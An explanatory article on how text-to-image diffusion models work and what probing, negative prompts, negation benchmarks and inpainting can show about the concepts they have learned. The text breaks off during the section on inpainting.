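# Probing what text-to-image diffusion models have learned about concepts, and what their images can and cannot show

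## How text-to-image diffusion works, and three kinds of claim about concepts

A text-to-image diffusion model is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, called the prompt, into an image. Its developers train it to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, using the prompt to guide each step. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022. Much of the research into how these models work has used Stable Diffusion because anyone can download and inspect its weights.

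A text-to-image diffusion model prompted for a dog will usually produce a picture of one, but it is harder to say whether this means the model has a concept of a dog. Researchers have studied questions like this by changing the inputs and looking at the pictures, and by reading or altering the numbers the networks compute. What either method can establish depends on what each part of the system does.

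### The parts of the system

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that most current systems follow. Running a diffusion model directly on pixels takes a lot of computing time, much of it used on detail that people can barely see. To save that time, the design uses an image autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and expand the grid back into a picture. The diffusion model removes noise only on this grid. In Stable Diffusion, the grid for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels is 64 by 64, with four numbers at each position.

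The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and the developers kept that half frozen while they trained the denoiser. The denoiser takes the noisy grid, the current step number and the prompt's vectors, and predicts the noise in the grid. In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input over several layers and then enlarges it again. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million.

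Later models use different networks but keep the same three parts. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both open models, combine CLIP with a language model called T5, while Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a vision-language model (*DiTailed*, 2026). The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen vision-language model as the encoder, an autoencoder that shrinks images by a factor of 16 in both height and width, and a transformer as the denoiser.

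The division between encoder and denoiser complicates any claim about what "the model" has learned. A vision-language model used as the encoder can answer questions about a photograph of a dog before it is connected to a denoiser. If the finished system responds sensibly to "the animal that barks", that ability may come from the encoder. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) steered Stable Diffusion's images by editing only its text encoder's output, before it reached the denoiser.

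### From noise to a picture

To train a denoiser, developers need noisy images whose noise they know exactly, so they make them. They take a clean image x_0 (in Stable Diffusion, its compressed grid), draw random noise, and mix the two:

x_t = √(a_t) · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · noise

a_t starts at 1, when the image is intact, and falls towards 0 at the last step, when only noise remains. When a_t is 0.5, the image and the noise each have a weight of 0.71. When it is 0.1, the image has a weight of 0.32 and the noise 0.95. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a straight line instead, (1 − t) · x_0 + t · noise, with t running from 0 to 1 (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). People still commonly call Stable Diffusion 3 a diffusion model.

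In each round of training, the program picks a captioned image, a random step t and fresh noise. The denoiser receives the image mixed with the noise, the step number and the encoded caption, and returns an estimate of the noise. The program then adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Anything the denoiser learns about dogs therefore comes from training to predict noise. The word "dog" in a caption helps only so far as it makes the noise easier to predict, perhaps because a brown smudge in the middle of the grid is now more likely to be fur than gravel.

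Suppose the prompt is "a dog asleep on a sofa". The text encoder converts it into vectors once. A random number generator, started from a chosen seed, fills the grid with noise. The denoiser predicts the noise, a fixed rule called the sampler removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner grid goes back into the denoiser. This typically repeats for thirty or fifty rounds in the research literature, though SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion, needs only one to four. The broad layout settles before the fine detail. After the last round, the autoencoder expands the grid into pixels. Changing the seed changes the dog and the sofa, so one picture is poor evidence of what a model tends to produce.

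Most systems also use guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence. The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions from the same noisy grid, and the sampler uses a combination of them. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, give the version for text, where the second prediction uses an empty prompt:

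guided prediction = (1 + w) · prediction with the prompt − w · prediction with the empty prompt

The sampler takes the prediction with the prompt and adds w times the difference between it and the prediction with an empty prompt. With w at 0, there is no guidance. With w at 6.5, the sampler multiplies the prediction with the prompt by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction with the empty prompt. A single network can supply both predictions because the developers delete the caption from a random share of the training examples. As w rises, the images fit the prompt better and resemble one another more, so a count of how many images contain a dog depends on w. Users can also replace the empty prompt with actual text to push the image away from that text.

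### Cross-attention and its maps

In a U-Net, the prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers. At each position on the grid, the layer computes a query vector from the image features there. It also computes a key vector and a value vector from each token of the prompt. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q holds the queries, K holds the keys, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. A token's weights across the grid form its attention map. The map for "dog" tends to be bright where the dog is taking shape.

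To test how far to trust these maps, *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) added up each word's maps over all layers and steps of Stable Diffusion 2 and compared the result with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. On a scale where 100 means perfect overlap, the maps scored 64.8 for common objects in everyday captions, compared with 20.4 for a mask covering the whole image. The maps for nouns did well, but those for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the things they described.

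The maps also affect the picture. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) used Google's Imagen model to generate an image twice from the same seed, changing one word of the prompt, such as "dog" to "cat". When they forced the second run to use the attention maps from the first, the composition stayed the same. When they reused only the seed, it often changed considerably. Forcing the old maps at every step could even prevent the new word from changing the object, so that replacing "bicycle" with "car" in the prompt still produced a bicycle. This is good evidence that the maps help determine where things go and what outline they have. It is weaker evidence about what "dog" contributes once the layout is in place, because the values carry the content, and they came from the new prompt.

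Most leading models no longer have separate cross-attention layers. *TIDE* (2026) describes the common replacement, in which text and image tokens join one sequence and attend to each other. Researchers can still extract maps from these models, but the text vectors now change from layer to layer, and mapping a word outside the prompt would require adding it to the prompt, which would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids changing the picture by using extra word vectors that take in information from the image but pass none back to it.

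### Three claims about a dog

Suppose a researcher runs the prompt "a dog" with a hundred seeds and gets ninety-seven pictures of dogs. Some people draw much stronger conclusions from results like this than others do.

The most modest kind of claim is about output, for example, that this system produces dogs under stated conditions, including the model version, the wording of the prompt, the number of steps and the value of w. The right evidence is a count over many seeds, provided that a person or program can reliably tell which pictures contain a dog. The claim covers the whole system, including the text encoder. Failures also depend on the conditions, so if one prompt never produces a dog, another still might.

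A claim about representation goes further, holding that some internal state stands for "dog" and that the denoiser uses this state when it draws one. Ninety-seven images of dogs do not establish this, because a system that had only linked the word to stored fragments of fur and snout might also do well on the researcher's count. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ask whether a system has learned superficial correlations between pixels and words or an underlying model of objects and how they are arranged in a scene.

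To show that a model represents a concept such as "dog", researchers need evidence that an internal state tracks the concept and that the state affects the image. The state should track dogs across breeds, poses and wordings, but not things that often appear with them, such as lawns and leashes. With the prompt and seed held fixed, changing the state should add, remove or alter the dog and leave most of the image unchanged. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. Otherwise, the researcher has only shown that the network is easy to disturb.

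Finally, someone may claim that the model understands what a dog is. The evidence needed depends on what understanding requires, which philosophers and researchers dispute. Understanding presumably takes more than producing a good likeness. Good evidence would show that the model can handle dogs in situations its training images did not cover, such as when they are seen from odd angles or half hidden, and can distinguish a living dog from a toy one. It would also show internal states that represent related facts, such as that dogs are animals and have four legs, and include signs that the model combines these facts in new cases. A single test on one concept cannot provide all this evidence.

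### Tests on images and evidence from inside

In an output-level test, the researcher changes the inputs or the sampling settings and judges only the images. They might reword the prompt, hide part of a picture and have the model fill it in (inpainting), or add a chosen amount of noise (the noise strength) to an existing picture and have the model denoise it. These tests require few resources, and many work on commercial systems whose weights are secret. They provide direct evidence for claims about output, but to draw conclusions about representation, the researcher must infer which mechanism would best explain the pattern of images.

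Internal evidence comes from a network's weights or its activations, the numbers that a layer computes while it processes one input. A common tool is the linear probe. Suppose a layer produces 1,280 numbers for each position. The researcher records them for a thousand pictures, labels the pictures that show a dog, and fits one weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for dogs and low for everything else. If the sum also sorts pictures not used in the fitting, the layer carries information about dogs in a simple form. With so many numbers, a probe can fit chance patterns, so Chen and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights and used the accuracy of those probes as a baseline.

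A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, and later papers are no less critical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not count probing alone as a mechanistic account of a network.

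Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that what a probe can decode from a network can differ from what the network uses. They trained an image classifier to count black shapes, then copied activations from one run into another (activation patching). In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count only poorly from the patches that contained a shape, yet copying the activations for one of those patches from a two-shape image into a one-shape run changed the answer from one to two. In the final layers, the probes' accuracy on such patches passed 90%, but copying the activations did not change the answer. The network was a small classifier with a toy task, so the layer-by-layer pattern may not hold in diffusion models, but probe accuracy alone cannot show whether those models use the information either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly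 reports that removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to name the concept in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on SDXL Turbo's activations from 1.5 million prompts. Their preferred version had 5,120 features per block of the denoiser, of which 160 could be active at any position.

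They then switched features on and off during generation. In one case they ran prompts for a cute pig and a cute bunny from the same noise, added some of the pig's features to the bunny's run and removed some of the bunny's own. The resulting animal had visible traits of both. This shows that the features help produce the image, which a probe could not have shown. When the researchers added a feature to the denoiser's predictions both with and without the prompt, the effects worked against each other, as one would expect because guidance subtracts one prediction from the other.

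Sparse autoencoders miss some of the information in a model's activations. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with about 50 of 3,840 features active. They captured 47% and 58% of the variance in the activations. If no feature for "dog" turns up, the model may still represent "dog" in the variance the autoencoder missed. Features also aren't labeled, so someone has to look at the images in which a feature is most active and decide what they have in common.

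### Concept detectors

Every output-level result depends on a concept detector, which is whatever is used to decide whether a picture contains, for example, a dog. Most interventions on activations depend on one too, because their effects also show up as pictures.

Image classifiers are one common choice. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) used the classifier ConvNeXt to judge how much images had changed after noising and denoising. ConvNeXt's top five guesses include the right label for 96.9% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into a thousand categories. But many of those categories are single dog breeds, so an image that changes from a malamute to a husky has changed class even though it still shows a dog.

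Another choice is a similarity score, usually from CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors and measures how closely the vectors align. The score is continuous, so the researcher has to set a cut-off. In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) treated two images as having the same content when their CLIP score was above 95. This method risks some circularity because early versions of Stable Diffusion take their text vectors from CLIP. If CLIP doesn't distinguish two concepts clearly, the generator may confuse them and the score may miss the error.

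Question-answering models take an image and a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" They can handle colours, counts and positions that a fixed list of classes cannot, but their answers may depend on the question's wording or on what usually appears in such a scene. Human ratings remain the reference standard, but they also need checking. Tang and colleagues gave every word and heat map to three raters, took the median score and discarded raters who failed attention tests.

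A method can also raise its score by exploiting the detector. Ho and Salimans had this concern about an earlier form of guidance, which pushed each image in the direction a classifier favoured. Good scores on classifier-based measures might then mean only that the images had fooled a classifier. Their own formula uses no classifier, so its scores can't be explained this way.

Ordinary detection errors matter most when the concept is rare. A detector might catch 95% of dogs and wrongly report a dog in 5% of pictures without one. If a model draws a dog in 2% of its images, this detector will report dogs in 6.8% of them, and nearly three-quarters of those reports will be false. To show that a model still occasionally draws dogs, or has stopped drawing them, researchers need the detector's error rates on that model's own pictures, which may be higher than its error rates on photographs.

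## Negative prompts: removing glasses from a portrait, and asking for a cup that is not red

A negative prompt is text that a user puts in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so that the sampler subtracts the prediction for that text. Someone who wants a portrait without glasses can enter "a portrait of a woman" as the prompt and "glasses" as the negative prompt. Ban and colleagues write the rule as:

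guided prediction = (1 + w) · prediction with the prompt − w · prediction with the negative prompt

Negative prompts require no extra training, because the denoiser only has to predict noise for a second text. The model doesn't need to handle negation either. The text encoder processes "glasses" exactly as it would if the user wanted glasses, and the minus sign in the formula steers the image away from them. A portrait without glasses produced this way is therefore not evidence that the model can interpret the word "without".

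### What the subtraction does

A real noise prediction contains thousands of numbers, but one invented number is enough to show how the rule behaves. In this example, that number represents how strongly a prediction pushes the picture towards glasses, and w is 6.5.

| "Glasses" signal with the prompt | Second text | "Glasses" signal with the second text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | empty | 0.1 | 7.5 × 0.9 − 6.5 × 0.1 = 6.1 |
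| 0.9 | "glasses" | 0.9 | 7.5 × 0.9 − 6.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| 0 | "glasses" | 0.9 | 7.5 × 0 − 6.5 × 0.9 = −5.85 |

With an empty negative prompt, guidance raises the signal for glasses from 0.9 to 6.1. With "glasses" as the negative prompt, the signal stays at 0.9, because the subtraction removes the amplification but not the original push towards glasses. The negative signal would have to be about 1.04 to bring the result down to zero. In the last row, nothing in the prompt's prediction favours glasses, but the sampler still subtracts 5.85, which pushes the picture away from glasses almost as strongly as ordinary guidance pushed towards them in the first row.

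The exact numbers depend on the software. *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (Desai and Vasconcelos, 2024) describes a version with three predictions, which starts from the prediction for the empty prompt and adds s times the difference between the positive and negative predictions. With s at 7.5, the second row of the table would be 0.1 and the third −6.65. Most systems use two predictions because that takes less computing, and practitioners report similar results from both versions at slightly different strengths.

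The overshoot happens because the formula applies the same weight whether or not glasses are forming. In *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Takagi and Sugiyama (2026) describe the weight needed to sample only pictures without the concept. The push away from the concept should scale with the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the current noisy picture belongs to the concept. The odds are 9 at p = 0.9, 1 at p = 0.5, and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the push should almost vanish when there is nothing to remove.

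Ordinary negative prompting never computes p. An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, estimates it from the model's own predictions during sampling, but with an error of unknown size. Takagi and Sugiyama instead train a small classifier during sampling. On simple artificial data, their sampler matched one given the right answer. They also point out that the strength setting w in the usual methods has no probabilistic meaning. Doubling w doesn't change the share of portraits with glasses by any fixed amount.

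### When a negative prompt takes effect

Ban and colleagues studied when negative prompts take effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 denoising steps. In one example, the attention for the word "glasses" in a positive prompt was on the woman's face within the first four steps. When the same word was used as a negative prompt, its attention did not reach the face until the eighth step. They call this the delayed effect. The denoiser makes the positive and negative predictions separately, and the two affect each other only through the noisy grid that both start from at the next step. The attention for the negative prompt therefore can't reach a face until the positive prompt has produced something like one.

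To measure the delay, they divided the strength of the negative word's attention map by that of the most closely related word in the positive prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses". They used 10 prompt pairs and 10 seeds. For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked around step 5 and then fell, which they attribute to the object disappearing from the picture. For adjectives, it started lower and levelled off around step 10. The negative prompt "rusty", for instance, can only attend to a coin after the coin has appeared in the image.

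They propose that negative prompts work by cancellation, in which the subtraction removes any pattern that the negative and positive predictions both contain in the same place. In a successful removal of a potted plant, the negative prompt's attention reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed removal, it reached the plant at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete. These are selected examples, and an attention map shows where a word has influence, not whether anything cancels there.

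A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the timing directly. Ban and colleagues switched the negative prompt on at different steps and counted how many steps it needed to remove the object. For one prompt pair, removal took about 10 steps when the negative prompt started at the first step, and about 4 when it started at the sixth. After step 11, the negative prompt no longer worked. This is expected if removal needs the object to be present in outline but not yet finished. But almost any disturbance in the middle steps might also have removed the object, which a run with an unrelated negative prompt could have tested.

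They then ran a larger test with 1,000 captions from each of six datasets and five seeds per caption. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images, listed the objects in each picture, and the researchers generated the picture again with one of those objects as the negative prompt. GPT-4V judged the removal successful in 63% of cases when the negative prompt was active throughout, and in 54% when it was active only in steps 5 to 15. (The paper swaps the labels on these two figures, but only this reading agrees with the 85% ratio it reports.) Human raters gave higher figures, 80% and 65%. But the shorter window produced the picture closer to the original in 83% of comparisons by GPT-4V and 88% by people.

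The object often stayed even when the negative prompt was active from start to finish. Stable Diffusion had just drawn the object, so failing to remove it doesn't show that the model lacked the concept. A failed removal may only mean that the subtraction came too late or in the wrong place.

### Reverse activation

Ban and colleagues found a case where using "glasses" as a negative prompt added glasses to a portrait, contrary to what the third row of the table might suggest. The portrait had no glasses when generated without a negative prompt, but they appeared when the negative prompt was used for the first three steps only. When it was kept on for longer, the glasses did not appear. They call this effect reverse activation.

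In Ban and colleagues' explanation, subtracting the Eiffel Tower from an empty sky leaves a tower-shaped trace, and a denoiser trained to turn faint shapes into plausible objects tends to turn that trace into a tower. They call this the inducing effect. While the negative prompt is on, its subtraction outweighs the pull towards the tower. When the negative prompt stops, the pull continues into the following steps and the tower appears, which they call the momentum effect.

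To test the inducing effect, they generated images from five prompt pairs, using 10 seeds each, with and without the negative prompt. They measured how much of the positive noise prediction lay along the direction of the negative one, and found more when the negative prompt was active. To test the momentum effect, they compared the noise predictions at neighbouring steps. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was as high as 0.995 over the first 25 steps.

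Neither measurement isolates the glasses. Two predictions made from the same noisy grid are mostly alike because both are estimates of the same noise. Only a small part of the "glasses" prediction concerns glasses, and subtracting the empty-prompt prediction would have brought that part out. The two amounts also come from separate runs whose grids had already drifted apart, and each is measured along the negative prediction from its own run. An unrelated negative prompt, such as "bicycle", might have produced a similar increase.

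The similarity between neighbouring steps is also unsurprising, because each step removes only a little noise. The next prediction should therefore resemble the last one for any prompt, whether or not glasses later appear. This similarity is also weak evidence about predictions many steps apart. Vectors with a similarity of 0.995 are almost 6 degrees apart, and over 25 steps such turns could add up to far more than a right angle.

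Ban and colleagues illustrate the effect with two examples, so chance remains a possible explanation. Any change to the early steps can rearrange a portrait, and the new version may happen to include glasses. Counting how often glasses appear would be a more direct test. Researchers could choose a prompt that rarely produces glasses, run it with several hundred seeds, and use "glasses", an unrelated word or nothing as the negative prompt in the first three steps. If the explanation is right, glasses should become clearly more common only in the "glasses" runs, and the increase should shrink as w falls.

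### Why subtraction does not trace a concept's boundary

Subtracting "glasses" from pictures of sunglasses, goggles and monocles does not reliably show which of them the model treats as glasses, because whether an object disappears also depends on how strongly the rest of the prompt favors it, on w and on the timing. Suppose the negative prompt "glasses" always produces a signal of 0.5 for goggles. If the positive prompt emphasizes goggles and produces a signal of 0.9, the result is 3.5 and the goggles probably stay. If it mentions them in passing and produces a signal of 0.4, the result is −0.25 and they probably disappear, even though the overlap between "glasses" and goggles has not changed.

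The appearance of glasses is no better as a guide. If glasses appear after a brief negative prompt, an overshoot may have produced them, and the last prompt the model followed contained nothing about glasses. The result also depends on the seed. Desai and Vasconcelos used "flying" as the negative prompt for an airplane standing on a runway and got the intended picture with one seed but not with another. For "a cat and a dog", the model kept drawing brown objects, so the user in their example tried several negative prompts before succeeding with "brown" and "ugly", even though brown is not the opposite of a cat and a dog in any ordinary sense.

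The same researchers also left the positive prompt empty and used "woman in black dress on the red carpet wearing a ring on the finger" as the negative prompt. Stable Diffusion produced a house with a garden. The original prompt had given distorted hands, and a caption of the house picture, "a white home with a garage and grass in the front yard", was a useful negative prompt for it. The researchers also tested the method on prompts with two objects, using a captioning model to write the negative prompts. Raters judged the new pictures more faithful to the prompt in 64% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 19%. Desai and Vasconcelos report that the method also beat random negative prompts and the standard lists that practitioners use.

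They conclude that people and diffusion models have different notions of negation, which they call a "semantic gap". The house is weak evidence for this. By their own derivation, sampling with only a negative prompt favours pictures that are common in general and unlikely under the prompt, and suburban houses fit that description well. A system whose concepts matched ours perfectly could produce the same house, because the formula does not select for an opposite in the human sense.

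The best-known picture from this kind of experiment is a face called Loab. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* recounts how an artist who posts as Supercomposite gave an image generator the prompt "Brando" with a negative weight and got a logo with the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". To see whether the opposite of the logo would be Marlon Brando, the artist gave a description of the logo a negative weight. The generator instead produced several pictures of the same older woman, with a desolate expression and red patches on her cheeks. When the artist combined one of these pictures with other images, the face kept reappearing, often in scenes of extreme gore. The artist described Loab as an island in the model's space of images that text could not reach.

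That may be true, but nothing in the story tests it. IFLScience reports that the artist would not name the system, so nobody can repeat the run. There is no count of how many seeds produced the woman, and no comparison with other negatively weighted phrases, which might each have led to a recurring face. Strong guidance makes pictures resemble one another anyway. The artist used the woman's picture as an input for later images, so her persistence in them also needs a comparison. Another striking portrait might have persisted just as often. To test whether Loab accounts for the gore, one would want to combine the same second images with an equally unhappy face unrelated to her, and have someone who didn't know which was which rate the results.

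### Negative guidance in models that need only a few steps

Many newer models can make a picture in one to eight steps. These models are trained to imitate a slower one, a technique called distillation, and usually run without a second prediction. Ordinary negative prompts tend to fail on them. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo for four steps, with a prompt for a Canadian winter landscape and the negative prompt "lake". The lake stayed, and the trees came out in garish colours. The delay Ban and colleagues found may be one reason. Their peak for nouns came a sixth of the way through the process, and the first step of a four-step model is a quarter of it, so the negative prediction has little time to respond to what the positive prompt has drawn.

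Several methods therefore do the subtraction inside the attention layers. NASA and NAG compute the attention output for each prompt and subtract the negative prompt's output from the positive prompt's at a fixed strength. NAG also limits how far the result can drift. Guo and Du instead put both prompts into a single attention calculation and reverse the sign of the negative tokens' values, leaving their keys unchanged. The more strongly a position on the grid matches "lake", the more is subtracted there. This is closer in spirit to the varying weight that Takagi and Sugiyama derive.

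*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) removes the overlap between the two prompts' outputs before subtracting the negative one. Suppose the positive output at some position is (1, 0) and the negative output is (0.6, 0.8). Plain subtraction gives (0.4, −0.8), which loses more than half of the wanted content. Their method subtracts only (0, 0.8), the part at right angles to the positive output, and leaves (1, −0.8). They tested it on FLUX-dev and the four-step FLUX-schnell, with objects that the model often adds when the prompt doesn't mention them, such as a bathtub in a bathroom. In a study, 111 people picked out pictures that fitted the prompt and lacked the unwanted object. The method scored 70.8% and the next best 52.0%. Without the step that removes the overlap, picture quality collapsed before the unwanted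 object disappeared.

Guo and Du's test was harder, since it asked for things like a bicycle without wheels. With no negative guidance, the unwanted part was missing from 19.5% of the pictures, according to an automatic judge. Their method raised this to 42.0%, or to 54.5% at a stronger setting that made more pictures fail to match the positive prompt. Ordinary guidance with 28 steps reached 30.0%. People checked only ten of the 200 prompts, so the exact figures depend heavily on the judge.

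They also gave Qwen-Image the same instruction in two ways. The unwanted part was missing from 19.0% of pictures when it was in the negative prompt, but from only 10.0% when the negation was in the main prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had to take the negation from the prompt, left the part out of 70.5% of pictures, so not all image generators have this difficulty.

### Asking for a cup that is not red

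Writing "a non-red cup" in the prompt instead tests whether the text encoder can represent the negation and the denoiser can act on it, because the formula does not subtract the unwanted concept. Guo and Du note that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses often produces one with glasses, sometimes more often than just asking for a scientist.

The most careful measurement so far is *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 4,800 prompts about colours, materials and four kinds of relation between objects: direction, distance, relative size and depth. The prompts come in matched forms, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and each contains up to two positive and two negated statements. A language model chose plausible combinations, because a prompt such as "a cup that is not flying" would be too easy to satisfy. Every named object must also appear,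 so a model can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. The researchers ran eleven model configurations with four seeds per prompt, without using the negative prompt, which produced 211,200 pictures.

Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. This selection shows the range, in per cent of pictures that were correct:

| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement |
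|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 |

The older and much weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores higher than Qwen-Image on negation, but it probably doesn't handle "non-red" any better. A model that often fails to make a cup red when asked will also often fail to make it red when told not to, and the benchmark counts the second failure as a success. Janus-Pro-7B, which has the highest negation score, is not a diffusion model.

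Colour had the largest drop, from 85.0% correct for positive statements to 31.3% for negated ones. A model that ignored "non-red" completely and drew cups evenly in the benchmark's ten colours would avoid red 90% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since the benchmark uses colours that suit the objects, and missing cups also count as errors. But the models drew the requested cup in the requested colour 85% of the time, so missing cups can't explain much of the gap. Most likely, the word "red" makes the cup red even when it is negated. One could check this by running the plain prompt "a photo of a cup" and counting the red cups. Elfatairy and colleagues describe such a control but leave it for later work.

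The score for distance fell only slightly, from 45.8% to 43.2%, but this doesn't show that models handle "not near" well. The benchmark counts every pair of objects as either near or far, so a model that ignored that part of the sentence would be right about half the time with or without the "not". Across all the prompts, when the program could identify both objects, negated statements about distance passed 48% of the time. The score for depth rose slightly, from 41.7% to 44.0%, but more than half of the negated statements about depth that passed did so only because the program could not tell which object was in front.

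The size of a drop is also a poor measure of how hard a category is to negate, because scores dropped more in categories where models did better on positive statements, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over the six categories. Colour started from a higher score, so it could drop further.

Of the 280,067 statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the picture showed something the prompt had ruled out. Another 25.9% failed because the picture lacked a property or relation that the prompt specified, and most of the rest involved missing or extra objects. Even when a single prompt contained one negated and one positive statement, the negated one accounted for 43% of the failures and the positive one for 26%.

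One possible cause is the text encoder, since models like CLIP are known to handle negation poorly. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version trained to distinguish captions with and without negation. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. A better encoder may not help much if the denoiser has never learned to respond to the distinction. However, the two runs used different guidance strengths, 9.0 and 7.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

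All of this applies to only one English phrasing for each kind of statement. People rarely write "non-red cup" in a caption, and a model might do better with "a cup in any colour except red".

### Whether the judges can handle "not"

The benchmark scores pictures with programs that find and outline objects and estimate their colour, material and depth. To check the scores, 36 people labelled 600 pictures, three to a picture. Elfatairy and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. Their programs scored 72.0 against the majority of the three raters, and the best of eight question-answering models, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 74.3. One rater scored 65.6 against the other two, although that comparison is harder because two people make a noisier standard than three.

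The programs accepted 36.8% of the pictures and the people 34.3%, so the models' low scores aren't explained by the programs being too strict. The measured agreement may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned the programs' thresholds on 140 of the same 600 pictures.

Negated statements were harder for everyone. All three people gave the same answer for 88% of the positive statements and 70% of the negated ones. On single negated statements, kappa was 56.4 for the programs, 60.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 59.7 for one person against the other two.

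The figures above come from positive questions, such as "Is the bench wooden?", where the right answer for a non-wooden bench is no. When Elfatairy and colleagues asked "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead, all eight question-answering models agreed less with people, by 1.3 to 18.8 points of kappa. Negating the question should always reverse the answer, but Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer 77.5% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 40.7%. A researcher who asks the judge the negated question may therefore be measuring the judge's trouble with negation as well as the generator's.

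Similarity scores do even worse. The CLIP score's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.39 for prompts with one positive statement and −0.01 for prompts with one negated statement, so a high CLIP score doesn't indicate whether the cup is free of red.

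## Masking: asking an image model to fill in a missing letter

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording a prompt by putting the question in a picture. Suppose a page has the word "cat" on several lines and "C_T" on another, with a blank square where the A should be. If an image model fills the square with a capital A, it has produced the right letter from the surrounding print alone. People mostly use this technique, called inpainting, to repair photographs or replace objects in them, but researchers also use it to check whether an edited model has forgotten a concept. How much a correct A reveals about the model's concept of the letter depends on how the model fills the square and on what else is on the page.

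### How a model fills a hole

Any diffusion model can inpaint without extra training if the sampler keeps resetting the visible part of the picture. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, describe the basic procedure, which starts with noise everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. The denoiser makes the whole picture slightly cleaner, including the hole.
2. The program takes the original picture and adds enough noise to match the new, lower noise level.
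3. It keeps the denoiser's result inside the hole and uses the noised original everywhere else.

With M equal to 1 at visible positions and 0 in the hole, the rule is:

x_(t−1) = M · (√a_(t−1) · original + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · fresh noise) + (1 − M) · denoiser's result

At the last step a is 1, so the visible pixels come back exactly as they were. The visible letters influence the hole because the denoiser processes both together. But the program adds noise to the visible part without regard to what is forming in the hole, so the two may not fit together. In one of Lugmayr and colleagues' examples, a picture of a dog had a hole in it, and the basic procedure filled the hole with fur that matched the dog's coat but made no sense in that place.

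Their remedy is to add some noise back to the combined picture and repeat the step, so that the hole and its surroundings can adjust to each other further. On 32 test images, doing each step four times reduced the average perceptual distance from the original from 0.168 to 0.134. Using the same computing time for four times as many ordinary steps reduced it only to 0.161. The network was the same throughout, so a senseless completion may come from the sampler and is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Zheng, Lan and Wang (2025) add in *LanPaint* that even the repeated version can get stuck on completions that are unlikely overall when it is used with fast samplers, which take large steps.

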